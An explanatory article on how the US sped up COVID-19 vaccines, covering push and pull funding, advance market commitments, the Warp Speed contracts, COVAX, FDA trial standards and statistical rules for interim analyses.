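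The spoiled Janssen doses were a different matter, because the vaccine worked. Emergent made 39 batches and lost 28, equivalent to about 420 million doses. Every factory rejects some batches, but Johnson & Johnson said Emergent's rejection rate was higher than it normally saw. This waste provided no insurance against a failed trial. It also reduced the benefit of starting early, because having a factory ready on time doesn't save months if the doses it makes are unusable.

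The 60 million expired AstraZeneca doses were partly a planned loss, because they had no authorized use in the United States. But some expired while the FDA was still deciding whether they were safe to export, and more might have reached other countries in time if the plant had been clean.

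## What did guaranteed purchases add?

A government that wants a vaccine quickly can pay for trials and factories while the work goes on, which is called push funding, or promise to buy the doses if they arrive, which is called pull funding. A company keeps push funding whatever the result but receives pull funding only if it delivers. Operation Warp Speed gave most of its companies both. Pfizer took only a promise to buy, and its vaccine was the first to win authorization, but this does not by itself show that the promise alone would have been enough.

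### Why companies are slow to build

The earlier example was a $1 billion factory for a vaccine with a 20 percent chance of success. A company that builds it before the trial ends will probably lose the whole billion. To break even on average, it has to earn $5 billion from a success, beyond the cost of making the doses.

It has good reason to doubt that buyers will pay that much, because governments and the public want a vaccine to be cheap once it works. The day before HHS announced its agreement with Pfizer in July 2020, Representative Jan Schakowsky told a Pfizer executive she was worried that the company had turned down federal money so it could "price gouge", NPR reported. The executive replied that Pfizer's pricing would reflect the "extraordinary times". The agreed price was $39 for a two-dose course.

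That was a tiny fraction of a course's value to society. Tabarrok's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) put that value at about $5,800 on average for the world's 2021 capacity.

Economists call the pressure on prices after the investment a hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model a company that first pays for its factory and then bargains over the price. By that time it cannot get its money back, so the buyer can push the price down towards the cost of production. Let c be the cost of making a dose, κ the cost of the capacity to make it, and β the company's share of the gains from the bargain. Ideally, the company would add capacity until one more dose was worth only c + κ to the buyer. In the model it stops sooner, when one more dose is worth:

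c + κ ÷ β

If production costs $2 a dose, capacity costs $3 and the company gets half the gains, it behaves as if capacity cost $6. It therefore doesn't build capacity for doses worth between $5 and $8 to the buyer, although they would cost only $5 in total. The company builds even less if its share of the gains is smaller.

Push funding reduces how much of its own money the company risks. If the government pays 80 percent of the cost of the $1 billion factory, a success has to earn the company only $1 billion. Pull funding leaves the company's risk unchanged but fixes the reward before it builds. A promise worth $5 billion above production costs would also persuade the company to build. The government would have to pay only one time in five, so the expected cost would be $1 billion, the same as buying the factory outright.

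The two methods no longer cost the same when the government wants several vaccines. Suppose a second company needs an identical factory but has a 50 percent chance of success. A promise of $2 billion would be enough for it. But if the government cannot tell the two companies apart, it has to offer both of them $5 billion, and its expected bill is $3.5 billion. It could have built both factories for $2 billion. This is a good reason for push funding when a portfolio includes long shots. Ahuja and colleagues concluded that buyers who want vaccines sooner should pay for capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while keeping some direct incentives for speed.

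A weakness of push funding is that officials have to choose which companies to pay, and the companies usually know more about their own chances than the officials do. A company paid for its effort also loses less when the project is delayed.

### Advance market commitments

In 2004, Kremer and the economist Rachel Glennerster proposed a form of pull funding called an advance market commitment for diseases such as malaria, whose patients are too poor to attract much research. Sponsors make a binding promise to buy or subsidise any product that meets a stated specification. In the original design, the sponsors set aside money to top up the price of each dose that a poor country buys. In return, the company agrees to keep the price low after the money runs out.

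A working group at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, turned the idea into a practical proposal between 2003 and 2005. Two of the group's 24 members declined to sign the recommendations, including Donald Light, who later became a prominent critic of the first attempt.

The right design depends on how close the product is to market. If nobody has invented the vaccine yet, the fund has to be large enough to make the research worthwhile, and its exact rules matter less. If the vaccine is nearly ready, the sponsors mainly want a bigger factory, and a simple subsidy per dose can fail completely. A company without competitors will eventually collect the whole fund, even with a small factory. A larger factory only brings the money in sooner, which has no extra value if the fund earns interest in the meantime. Kremer and his co-authors therefore recommend tying the money to the amount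 that a company commits to supply. A "forcing contract", which fixes the capacity, is better still.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes pull funding as a supplement to direct research support.

### The pneumococcal commitment

The first real test of guaranteed purchases began in 2007, when the Gates Foundation and five countries pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. A vaccine had been on the market since 2000, but it was expensive and did not cover the strains common in developing countries. Vaccines that did cover them were already in late-stage trials.

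Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, launched the programme in 2009. It offered ten-year supply contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose, and estimated the need at 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply 15 percent of that, or 30 million doses a year, secured the same share of the fund. It received this $225 million as an extra $3.50 on each of its early doses. Pfizer and GSK each signed up for 30 million doses a year in 2010 and expanded their commitments later.

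By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, with enough doses each year for more than 50 million children. Kremer and his colleagues estimated that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but the commitment deserves credit only for doses that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

The purchase commitment piloted for pneumococcal vaccines probably did little for research. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2016), an independent evaluation, found "very little influence" on the pace of development, because two suitable vaccines were already well advanced. A later evaluation of the whole pilot, published by Gavi, also found no evidence that it had accelerated products already in development. When Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, said that the commitment had contributed to the Pfizer and GSK vaccines, Manica Balasegaram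 of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) replied in Development Today that this was "simply not true", and the timing supports him.

The evidence on production and delivery is better. Boston Consulting Group found that Pfizer and GSK had expanded capacity in response to the commitment and its supply contracts. Kremer and his colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. They calculated that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had risen as slowly.

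This comparison is useful but fairly weak. It rests on one other vaccine, and the pneumococcal programme also had a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization and other help with its introduction. According to Gavi's evaluation, demand would plausibly have been high anyway. The economists helped design the pilot, although they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. A review of their paper in *Unjournal Evals* recommended further robustness checks on the estimates.

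Critics also said the sponsors had paid too much. Light (2011), in *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI*, called the commitment a costly "surplus contract" and blamed it for much of Gavi's funding shortfall. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) found that 82 percent of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which had no competitors in the programme for a decade. It also blamed low early forecasts for shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. The two companies had expanded only enough to meet their contracts, and 23 countries had to delay their programmes.

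Kremer and his colleagues replied that paying too little is more dangerous than paying too much, because children go without a vaccine if a company refuses to take part. They calculated that $3.50 was a better price than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk of refusal, though that threshold depends heavily on what else the savings would have bought. They conceded that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less.

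The money seems to have brought existing vaccines to poor countries sooner, though probably at a higher price than necessary. This result is much weaker evidence that a promise to buy can speed up invention.

### The six American contracts

Operation Warp Speed borrowed from this idea, but its contracts were mostly advance purchase agreements, each made with one named company for a product that did not yet exist or that regulators had not yet authorized. A company without a contract could not claim the money by producing a vaccine that met the specification. Officials negotiated separately with each company, partly because some were closer to a finished vaccine than others.

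GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) values the awards made between March and November 2020 at $12.8 billion, for development and an initial 600 million doses. The table compares the six production awards, which were for 100 million doses each and total $8.75 billion.

| Company | Award, 2020 | When the government paid | What happened if the work stopped |
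|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion, July | On delivery, after authorization or licensing | Settlement at no cost to the government if safety or efficacy data ended development |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion, August | At milestones, without authorization | Government could end the contract if authorization failed, or for its own convenience |
| Janssen | $1 billion, August | At milestones, without authorization | Full payment for finished doses and part payment for unfinished ones |
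| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October | At milestones, without authorization | Payment for the share of work done and reasonable costs of stopping |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July | At milestones, without authorization | Negotiated reimbursement for work done |
| Sanofi/GSK | $1.8 billion, July | At milestones, without authorization | Negotiated reimbursement for work done |

Pfizer's contract was almost pure pull funding. The government would pay $19.50 a dose, but only for doses that arrived after the FDA had authorized or licensed the vaccine. If the trial failed, Pfizer would bear the loss. Kremer and his co-authors thought the contract was well designed because it resembled a forcing contract and came when Pfizer still had large investments to make. The contract also gave the government an option on up to 500 million more doses.

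Moderna's production contract shared the risk between the company and the government. The government paid $12.25 a dose, in instalments as Moderna reached milestones, which helped the company's cash flow. The contract also included a pull incentive of another $3.00 a dose if Moderna won authorization by 31 January 2021. Moderna won it six weeks before the deadline, and the bonus was worth $300 million on the first 100 million doses. The bonus rewarded early authorization, but early delivery was the harder problem that winter.

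Moderna's price per dose was lower than Pfizer's, but it excluded the government's development funding, which NPR put at $955 million by the summer of 2020. The government later bought two more lots of 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose. With development funding included, all 300 million doses cost an average of roughly $19 each, very close to what Pfizer charged for its first order. The government therefore paid about the same per dose under either arrangement, but if the vaccines had failed, it would have lost nothing with Pfizer and possibly more than a billion dollars with Moderna.

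The right to end a contract limited that loss. Officials could drop a company as they learned more about its vaccine, usually by paying for the work done so far. Moderna agreed to unusually strict terms. If the government ordered it to stop, the pause could last no more than 30 days instead of the usual 90, and Moderna could not claim extra payment for continuing to work despite the order. AstraZeneca had better protection. If the government withdrew because it thought that best, it still owed AstraZeneca some milestone payments in full, regardless of how much work was complete. Such terms make a company more willing to start early because it knows it will not bear the whole cost if the government changes its mind.

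Push funding bought the government some control as well as access to the factories. By GAO's count, all five companies other than Pfizer had accepted federal support for development. These five also agreed to license their vaccines to another manufacturer if they went bankrupt or chose to stop making them. The Congressional Research Service treated AstraZeneca and Novavax as suppliers of doses only. These categories are hard to separate because many awards combined development, factory work and purchases.

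That narrow safeguard did not apply if a company raised its price, if the government simply wanted a second producer, or if a factory had quality problems, so it would not have helped with the spoiled doses at Emergent's plant. Pfizer's contract had no such clause. According to NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections*, the contract also ruled out any federal right to "march in" and take over the product. HHS defended the terms by saying that the government had not paid for Pfizer's research.

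### Would a promise to buy have been enough?

Pfizer's experience is the best argument for relying on pull funding. According to Slaoui, the company said from the first day that it wanted no money in advance, only the assurance of a market if the vaccine worked. A Pfizer executive told Congress that the company had declined federal funding to move as quickly as possible. Its vaccine was authorized a week before Moderna's.

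But few companies could have done the same. Pfizer had revenue of more than $50 billion in 2019 and could pay for a large trial and new production lines itself. Moderna had never brought a product to market, and a purchase guarantee that paid out in December would not have covered its supplier bills in August.

The Pfizer vaccine did receive some push funding. In September 2020, the German government awarded a grant of up to €375 million to BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, which had designed the vaccine. Public support for mRNA vaccines also began well before the pandemic. In 2013, for example, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop its platform.

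The American order was probably not Pfizer's only reason to go ahead, either. If the vaccine had a 22 percent chance of success, as in the economists' model, the $1.95 billion order was worth only about $430 million in expected revenue, before subtracting the cost of making doses. Pfizer could also expect further American orders and sales in other countries. A vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people would have no such market.

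The contract also did little to prevent Pfizer's shortfall in late 2020. It gave only estimated due dates, which the company could change for reasons outside its control, and did not expressly give officials the right to check those reasons. The government paid on delivery, so late doses delayed Pfizer's payment, but the company faced no further penalty. Paul Mango, the HHS official, told NPR that the government could hardly refuse doses from the only authorized manufacturer. In December, officials gave Pfizer priority access to some supplies, help that the other five companies already had.

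A purchase guarantee alone can work for a rich company with a strong candidate and a large market. If Operation Warp Speed had offered only purchase guarantees, the United States might still have had Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, but Moderna's would probably have arrived later or in smaller quantities, and the country depended on both.

### Promises that are hard to write or keep

Any sponsor that promises to buy a product has to define success years in advance. This is difficult because a company might make something that meets the specification but is of little use. Kremer and his co-authors show that a threat to refuse payment is weak if the money is locked in a fund that the sponsor cannot spend on anything else. The sponsor and the company then both gain by approving a useless product and splitting the fund.

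The economists propose that the country using the vaccine pay a small part of the price. Because the country gains nothing from a useless vaccine, it would refuse to buy one, and the company would receive no subsidy. They call this a "kill switch". Without it, in their model, a company may do better to skip the research and collect its share of the subsidy anyway.

A purchase contract was much easier to write for Covid-19 vaccines than it would be for a product with no accepted test and no regulator, such as a method for making AI systems safe. The government wanted a product that prevented a known disease, and large trials could measure whether it did. Pfizer's contract left the FDA to judge whether the vaccine was good enough, so neither the buyer nor the seller had to decide.

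The buyer may also break its promise. After a company has invested, a government can change its priorities or use its power to demand a lower price. Sponsors usually guard against this by committing the money in advance so that they cannot take it back. If a sponsor can keep whatever it does not spend, it loses every dollar it pays and bargains as hard as if it had promised nothing. The pneumococcal sponsors signed legally binding agreements for this reason. But a sponsor that cannot take its money back is also tempted to approve a useless product, so an advance market commitment needs both an irrevocable fund and an independent judge of quality.

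### COVAX and the queue

Advance purchase agreements create another problem when many governments want the same doses. An early order can add to the world's supply by paying for a new production line, or it can just move the buyer ahead of others in the queue for existing supply. Most orders in 2020 did some of both.

Even the United States could lose its place in line for doses. Scott Gottlieb, a Pfizer board member, said in December 2020 that the government had repeatedly turned down doses for the second quarter of 2021, and that Pfizer had then made agreements with other countries. Azar replied that Pfizer had refused to commit to a delivery date. Two weeks later the government bought another 100 million doses for $2.05 billion.

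Poorer countries could not recover so easily. COVAX, an international scheme co-led by Gavi, was meant to buy vaccines for countries that could not compete for them. It included a $2 billion advance market commitment that offered manufacturers guaranteed volumes before their vaccines were licensed. By the time COVAX had raised much of its money, richer governments had reserved a large share of the early supply. By April 2021 the United States alone had ordered more than four doses per adult. It had also required large-scale domestic production, which made its own deliveries more secure but not those of other countries.

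COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and in the spring of 2021 India held back exports to deal with its own epidemic. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of that year but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022.

A larger purchase promise would have helped only if it had come early enough to build factories. Higher prices might have attracted more capacity, but they would also have made vaccines harder for poor countries to afford. *World Can Have Covid Boosters and Its First Doses, Too*, a column in BloombergQuint, argued that buyers should avoid this dilemma by paying for new production lines as part of their orders. This applies the economists' argument for push funding to the whole world.

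Sponsors have since tried advance market commitments in other fields, including one launched by companies such as Stripe and McKinsey for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Much of that technology is still far from ready for large-scale use, like a malaria vaccine and unlike the pneumococcal vaccines of 2007, so this commitment is a better test of whether a promise to buy can speed up an invention.

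## How were trial phases overlapped, and what standards stayed in place?

The companies shortened the trials mainly by starting each phase before the previous one had finished. If the trials had taken the usual number of years, factories and guaranteed orders would have saved little time.

### Moderna's and Pfizer's trials

| Stage, 2020 | Moderna | Pfizer/BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteers | 16 March, phase 1 | April, in a German trial |
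| Next step | 29 May, phase 2, with 600 volunteers | 29 April, a single study covering phases 1, 2 and 3 |
| Large trial | 27 July, phase 3, with about 30,000 volunteers | 27 July, the last part of the single study, with about 44,000 volunteers |

Moderna ran three separate trials. In phase 1, researchers gave groups of about 15 people two injections of 25, 100 or 250 micrograms, according to *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*. One volunteer on the lowest dose withdrew after developing hives. Fever-like symptoms affected 40 percent of the 100-microgram group and 57 percent of the 250-microgram group.

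Phase 2 of Moderna's vaccine trials began ten weeks after phase 1 did, according to the dates in *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* describes phase 2 as a dose-finding study that compared 50 and 100 micrograms with a placebo. But Moderna began giving phase 3 volunteers 100 micrograms only two months after phase 2 began. The two injections are 28 days apart, so by then researchers had followed even the first phase 2 volunteers for only about a month after their second injection.

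Pfizer and BioNTech combined the phases in one study, whose start date and full title appear in *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. BioNTech had four candidate vaccines, according to *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines*. The companies first compared candidates and doses, then took one candidate, at 30 micrograms, into the large trial without setting up a new study.

The FDA encouraged such "seamless" designs in its June 2020 guidance, reprinted in *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020). Companies had to state in advance which safety and antibody results would allow them to go on to the next stage. They also had to send the FDA a summary of the data at each stage and get its agreement before moving on.

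GAO found that by January 2021 five of the programme's six companies had begun phase 3, all before completing phase 1. A phase 1 trial isn't complete until researchers have finished following the volunteers, long after they have the first safety and antibody results. All six companies collected those early results from a small group before they moved to large trials. The FDA also wanted data from a few hundred people for each dose and age group before thousands received the vaccine.

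### Less waiting, and a little more risk

Some of the time saved came from faster data reviews. One company told GAO that it might normally take six months to review its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, and would meet with the FDA to discuss the plan. For its COVID-19 vaccine, it took three weeks to review the data and begin moving to phase 3.

Overlapping the phases mostly removed waiting. The company still had its phase 2 results, and an overlapping trial can collect the same data as one run on its own. Skipping phase 2, or authorizing the vaccine on antibody levels alone, would have removed evidence.

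During a six-month review between trial phases, a delayed side effect may show up in a few hundred volunteers before tens of thousands of others receive the vaccine. If the phases overlap, those others receive it before anyone knows about the side effect. HHS's claim that the programme added no product risk leaves out this extra risk to trial volunteers.

The FDA was particularly worried about enhanced respiratory disease, in which vaccination makes a later infection worse. This had happened decades earlier to infants given an experimental vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, and researchers had seen similar lung damage in animals given vaccines against two other coronaviruses. The FDA therefore asked companies to keep people at high risk of severe COVID-19 out of the first trials. It also wanted the large trials to have rules for stopping if severe cases accumulated among the vaccinated,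 and it recommended that independent experts monitor the results. In the 2023 edition of *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, the FDA noted that use of the vaccines had not been associated with enhanced disease.

### Why the FDA set two efficacy thresholds

Under the June 2020 guidance, the main result of a phase 3 trial had to show an estimated efficacy of at least 50 percent, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 percent. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and it narrows as the trial records more cases of disease.

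The examples below show why the FDA needed both numbers. They assume equal-sized vaccine and placebo groups and use a 95 percent confidence interval.

| Cases among the vaccinated | Cases in the placebo group | Estimated efficacy | Lower end of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50% | −61% | Fails, too uncertain |
| 375 | 625 | 40% | 32% | Fails, too weak |
| 53 | 111 | 52% | 33% | Passes |
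| 8 | 162 | 95% | 90% | Passes |

In the first example, the estimate reaches 50 percent, but with only 15 cases the difference could easily be luck. The efficacy might even be negative, meaning that the vaccine increases the risk of disease. The second trial has enough cases to show fairly clearly that the vaccine prevents only about 40 percent of disease. The first vaccine would have passed a rule with only the 50 percent threshold, and the second would have passed a rule with only the 30 percent threshold.

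The third example is close to the weakest result that Pfizer planned for. The journal Science reported that Pfizer's statisticians designed the trial to end after 164 cases and to succeed if efficacy was at least 52.3 percent. (That minimum corresponds to 111 cases in the placebo group and 53 in the vaccine group. Science gives the second figure as 85, apparently by mistake.) The last example is Pfizer's actual result. Both thresholds also applied to any interim analysis, an early look at the data planned in advance.

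The FDA appeared to be setting a precedent by specifying an efficacy rate for approval, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. Experts disagreed about whether 50 percent was too low or too high, Heidt reported in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*.

The FDA also refused to let companies take a much larger shortcut and rely on antibody levels, which they could have measured within weeks. The agency can sometimes approve a product based on its effect on a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. But nobody yet knew what level of antibodies, if any, protected people from COVID-19, so the FDA required direct evidence that a vaccine prevented infection or disease.

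The experience of CureVac, a German company, suggests that it was wise to keep requiring large trials. Its vaccine used mRNA, like Pfizer's and Moderna's, and had done well enough in early tests to reach a large trial. Its efficacy in that trial was only 48.2 percent, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*, just below the FDA's minimum.

### Two months of follow-up

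A trial can show that a vaccine works before researchers have followed the volunteers for very long. In October 2020 the FDA published the advice it had been giving companies about emergency authorization. It said an application should include phase 3 data with a median follow-up of at least two months after the final dose, meaning that at least half of the volunteers had been followed for that long.

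For safety, the advice also required at least a month of follow-up for serious side effects in well over 3,000 vaccinated people. The FDA generally wanted at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group, so that it could compare the vaccine and placebo groups for signs of enhanced disease.

The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines* reported that FDA officials told the White House they needed two months of follow-up to identify possible side effects and make sure that protection did not fade quickly. The FDA told GAO that most adverse events appear within about six weeks of vaccination. Two months was therefore a reasonable minimum, though it was too short to show how long protection lasted.

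The rule also made authorization before the 3 November presidential election almost impossible. Pfizer's large trial had opened on 27 July, with two injections three weeks apart. Even the first volunteer could not be two months past the second injection until mid-October, and the median volunteer would reach that point several weeks later.

President Trump said on 23 September that the White House "may or may not" approve the guidance, and called it a political move. Officials then delayed it. On 5 October a senior official said the White House saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *White House blocks updated FDA guidelines on vaccine approval*. The guidance was not legally binding, but a 2019 executive order had tightened White House control over such documents.

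The next day the FDA bypassed the block by including the criteria in a briefing document for its outside vaccine advisers, who were due to meet on 22 October. The White House approved the guidance shortly afterwards, according to The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*.

The companies did not oppose the rule. Moderna had already agreed to wait until late November at the earliest, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines*. On 16 October, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote that his company could not apply before the third week of November.

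Trump later accused Pfizer, the FDA and the Democrats of holding back the vaccine's results until after the election. The journal Science found no evidence that politics had affected the timing, and the companies denied that it had. After Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November, the two-month rule delayed its application by only about two weeks.

### What the companies did late or left out

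At least half of the companies had not completed certain animal studies of safety and efficacy when they started phase 1. Some ran the studies alongside the human trials, and a few of those studies were still going in January 2021, when the vaccines were already in late-stage trials. Others relied on animal data from earlier vaccines made with the same platform. One company considered a separate study of its COVID-19 vaccine unnecessary because more than ten toxicology studies of its platform had raised no safety concerns.

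The FDA let a company test for enhanced disease in animals at the same time as phase 1 if its vaccine produced the right kind of immune response, but the company had to address that risk before enrolling large numbers of people. A company could also start phase 1 with an unaudited draft of its toxicology report, as long as the FDA received the final version within 120 days.

Earlier data from a platform is useful evidence about ingredients that stay the same, such as the fat particle around the mRNA, but weaker evidence about the new spike protein, because nobody had tested it before.

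One company told GAO that the emergency also left it no time to find the lowest effective dose. It chose a dose that people tolerated, that produced a good immune response and that had the greatest chance of working, and accepted that this dose might be higher than necessary. That was a sensible way to avoid a failed trial, but it may have limited how many people could be vaccinated while vaccine was scarce. If half the dose had worked equally well, the same amount of bulk vaccine would have protected twice as many people.

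The largest concession was to let millions of people receive the vaccines before the companies had the six months of safety data usual for a licence. The FDA still told companies to plan for longer follow-up and to explain how they would collect enough data for a licence.

Because of the authorizations, researchers also permanently lost the chance to collect some evidence. The FDA had wanted them to follow volunteers for one to two years if possible, to see how long protection lasted, and told companies that an authorization was not in itself a reason to end the blinded comparison. But once a vaccine was available, it became difficult to ask people to stay on a placebo. In Moderna's trial, 12,649 people in the placebo group went on to receive the vaccine, according to *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*, about five in every six. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points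 out that this made a long-term blinded study impossible.

The FDA also relaxed some checks on factories. Because the pandemic made travel difficult, its staff could review a plant's records and past compliance instead of visiting. The FDA still expected each factory to make at least three batches showing that its process was consistent, and to have a design that prevented cross-contamination. The Emergent plant showed that these requirements helped only if officials acted on what they found.

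### Did the FDA lower its standards?

On the day the FDA issued its June guidance, commissioner Stephen Hahn told a Senate committee that "we will not cut corners in our decision making" (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine guidance, setting 50% effectiveness threshold*).

The efficacy record supports him. The FDA went beyond the legal minimum for emergency use and required at least one well-designed phase 3 trial with "clear and compelling" results. Earlier in 2020, it had used the same emergency powers for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and for convalescent plasma, the blood plasma of recovered patients, under criteria The Washington Post described as far less rigorous. Both authorized vaccines cleared the efficacy thresholds by a wide margin.

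The FDA kept its standard for a licence but let the public have the vaccines before the companies had met it. This gave up some certainty about safety to save time. It was a good exchange in December 2020, because the disease was killing large numbers of people and most side effects appear early. On safety, though, HHS was wrong to say that the programme left product risk unchanged.

The FDA removed the fixed 50 percent efficacy threshold from the October 2023 edition of the guidance (Gingery, 2023, *US FDA Removes Minimum Efficacy Bar For COVID-19 Vaccines*). Companies now had to show only that their efficacy estimates and confidence intervals were "appropriately justified", according to Pink Sheet. The threshold had already posed a problem when Moderna sought authorization for children under six, in whom the vaccine's estimated efficacy was around 50 percent or lower.

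This change came after the public health emergency and does not affect the 2020 decisions. The FDA has since become stricter in some respects. In May 2025 it announced that it would require new placebo-controlled trials before approving COVID-19 vaccines for people not at higher risk (KFF, *How Could FDA's New Guidance Affect COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage in the U.S.?*, 2025). It recommended six months of follow-up and, ideally, a lower confidence bound above 30 percent (Patient Care Online, *FDA Narrows COVID-19 Vaccine Access to High-Risk Groups*). That August, HHS announced the end of all emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines (Al-Faruque, *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use*, 2025).

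### Approval before phase 3 in Russia and China

Russia and China allowed vaccines to be used without waiting for phase 3 results. On 11 August 2020 Russia registered Sputnik V, a viral-vector vaccine, after early trials in 76 people and before phase 3 had begun. China approved a viral-vector vaccine from CanSino for its armed forces in June. In July it began an emergency programme that gave inactivated-virus vaccines from Sinopharm and Sinovac to health workers and other groups.

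Later trials found that the vaccines worked, though not equally well. Sputnik V's developers reported an efficacy of about 92 percent in February 2021, but outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published figures and asked for the underlying data without success. Sinovac's vaccine had an efficacy of about 84 percent in a Turkish trial but only 51 percent in a Brazilian trial of health workers. The Brazilian estimate would have passed the FDA's test by one percentage point, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 36 percent.

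The two governments could not have known this when they approved the vaccines. If they had chosen one like CureVac's, they would have given many people a false sense of protection. The FDA warned in June 2020 that authorizing a vaccine before the large trials were complete could also make its effectiveness harder to demonstrate, since people who can get a vaccine have less reason to risk receiving a placebo.

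Early approval saved Russia little time. It approved its vaccine in August 2020 but began large-scale vaccination only in December, the same month as the United States.

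## How could the trials report early without inflating the chance of error?

The FDA would not authorize a vaccine without a phase 3 result, but a company could get a result long before its trial ended. Pfizer planned to follow its volunteers for two years, yet it announced its first efficacy result on 9 November 2020, fifteen weeks after the large trial opened. Early results are risky because they rest on little data, and because repeated checks make it more likely that an ineffective vaccine will look effective by chance. The companies dealt with both problems by deciding in advance when to check the data and how strong the evidence would have to be each time.

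### Counting cases instead of days

Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca ran event-driven trials, which time their analyses by the number of volunteers who have fallen ill, in this case with Covid-19. The design makes sense because nearly all the information about efficacy comes from the people who get the disease. If 8 vaccinated volunteers and 162 volunteers on placebo fall ill, the estimate is about 95 percent whether each group has 18,000 members or 180,000. Adding volunteers helps mainly because a larger trial collects its cases sooner.

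Researchers can calculate efficacy from the number of cases in each group alone when the two groups are equal in size and followed for the same length of time. AstraZeneca's US trial gave the vaccine to twice as many volunteers as the placebo, so equal numbers of cases in the two groups would have meant an efficacy of 50 percent.

Pfizer's trial protocol shows how a target number of cases determines the number of volunteers. The company wanted a 90 percent chance of success if the vaccine was really 60 percent effective, which required about 164 cases. It assumed that 1.3 percent of the placebo group would fall ill in a year, or 0.65 percent in six months. With 17,600 usable volunteers in each group, six months would produce about 114 cases in the placebo group and 46 in the vaccine group, close to the target. The company expected to exclude a fifth of its volunteers from the analysis, so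 it planned to enrol about 44,000.

The epidemic then spread faster than Pfizer had assumed. In *SARS-COV-2 Vaccine Trials*, a talk comparing the four leading American trials, Viele (2021) estimated from October 2020 case counts that 1.25 percent of a placebo group would fall ill in 100 days, about three and a half times the rate Pfizer had assumed. A trial with a fixed six-month deadline would have run until late January however fast cases rose, while an event-driven trial finished sooner. If the epidemic had faded, the event-driven trial would have continued until it had enough cases. The company also could not choose to stop on a day when the numbers happened to look good.

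### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers accept a result as real if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. If they check the data once, at the end, they have a 5 percent chance of a false positive. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first positive result, the chance is about 14 percent. It is 19 percent with ten checks and 25 percent with twenty.

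Repeated looks raise the chance of error because the difference between the groups drifts up and down by luck as cases arrive, and it has to be over the threshold at only one look. Five separate trials would raise that chance even more, to 23 percent. Repeated looks at one trial raise it less because each look includes all the earlier data.

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter level throughout, which for five looks is 1.6 percent. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the level should be extremely strict at first and then relax. With five equally spaced looks, their rule requires the result at look k to lie at least this many standard errors from zero:

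2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

A standard error measures how much a result typically varies by luck. A trial with a single look needs 1.96 of them.

| Look | O'Brien–Fleming: standard errors needed | O'Brien–Fleming: significance level | Pocock: significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 1.6% |

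Both rules keep the total chance of a false positive at 5 percent. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires a very strong result for a trial to succeed early, but leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as if nobody had looked at the data before. Pocock's rule makes it easier to succeed early, but the final test is harder to pass.

A trial in an epidemic can rarely keep its looks equally spaced, because dozens of cases may arrive while staff are preparing the data. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with error spending. They treated the permitted chance of error as a budget and drew a curve showing how much of it the researchers may have used by any point in the trial. If a look comes late, the statisticians read the curve at the number of cases they actually have. For a total error of 2.5 percent, the curve that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's rule is:

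error spent = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24 ÷ √t)]

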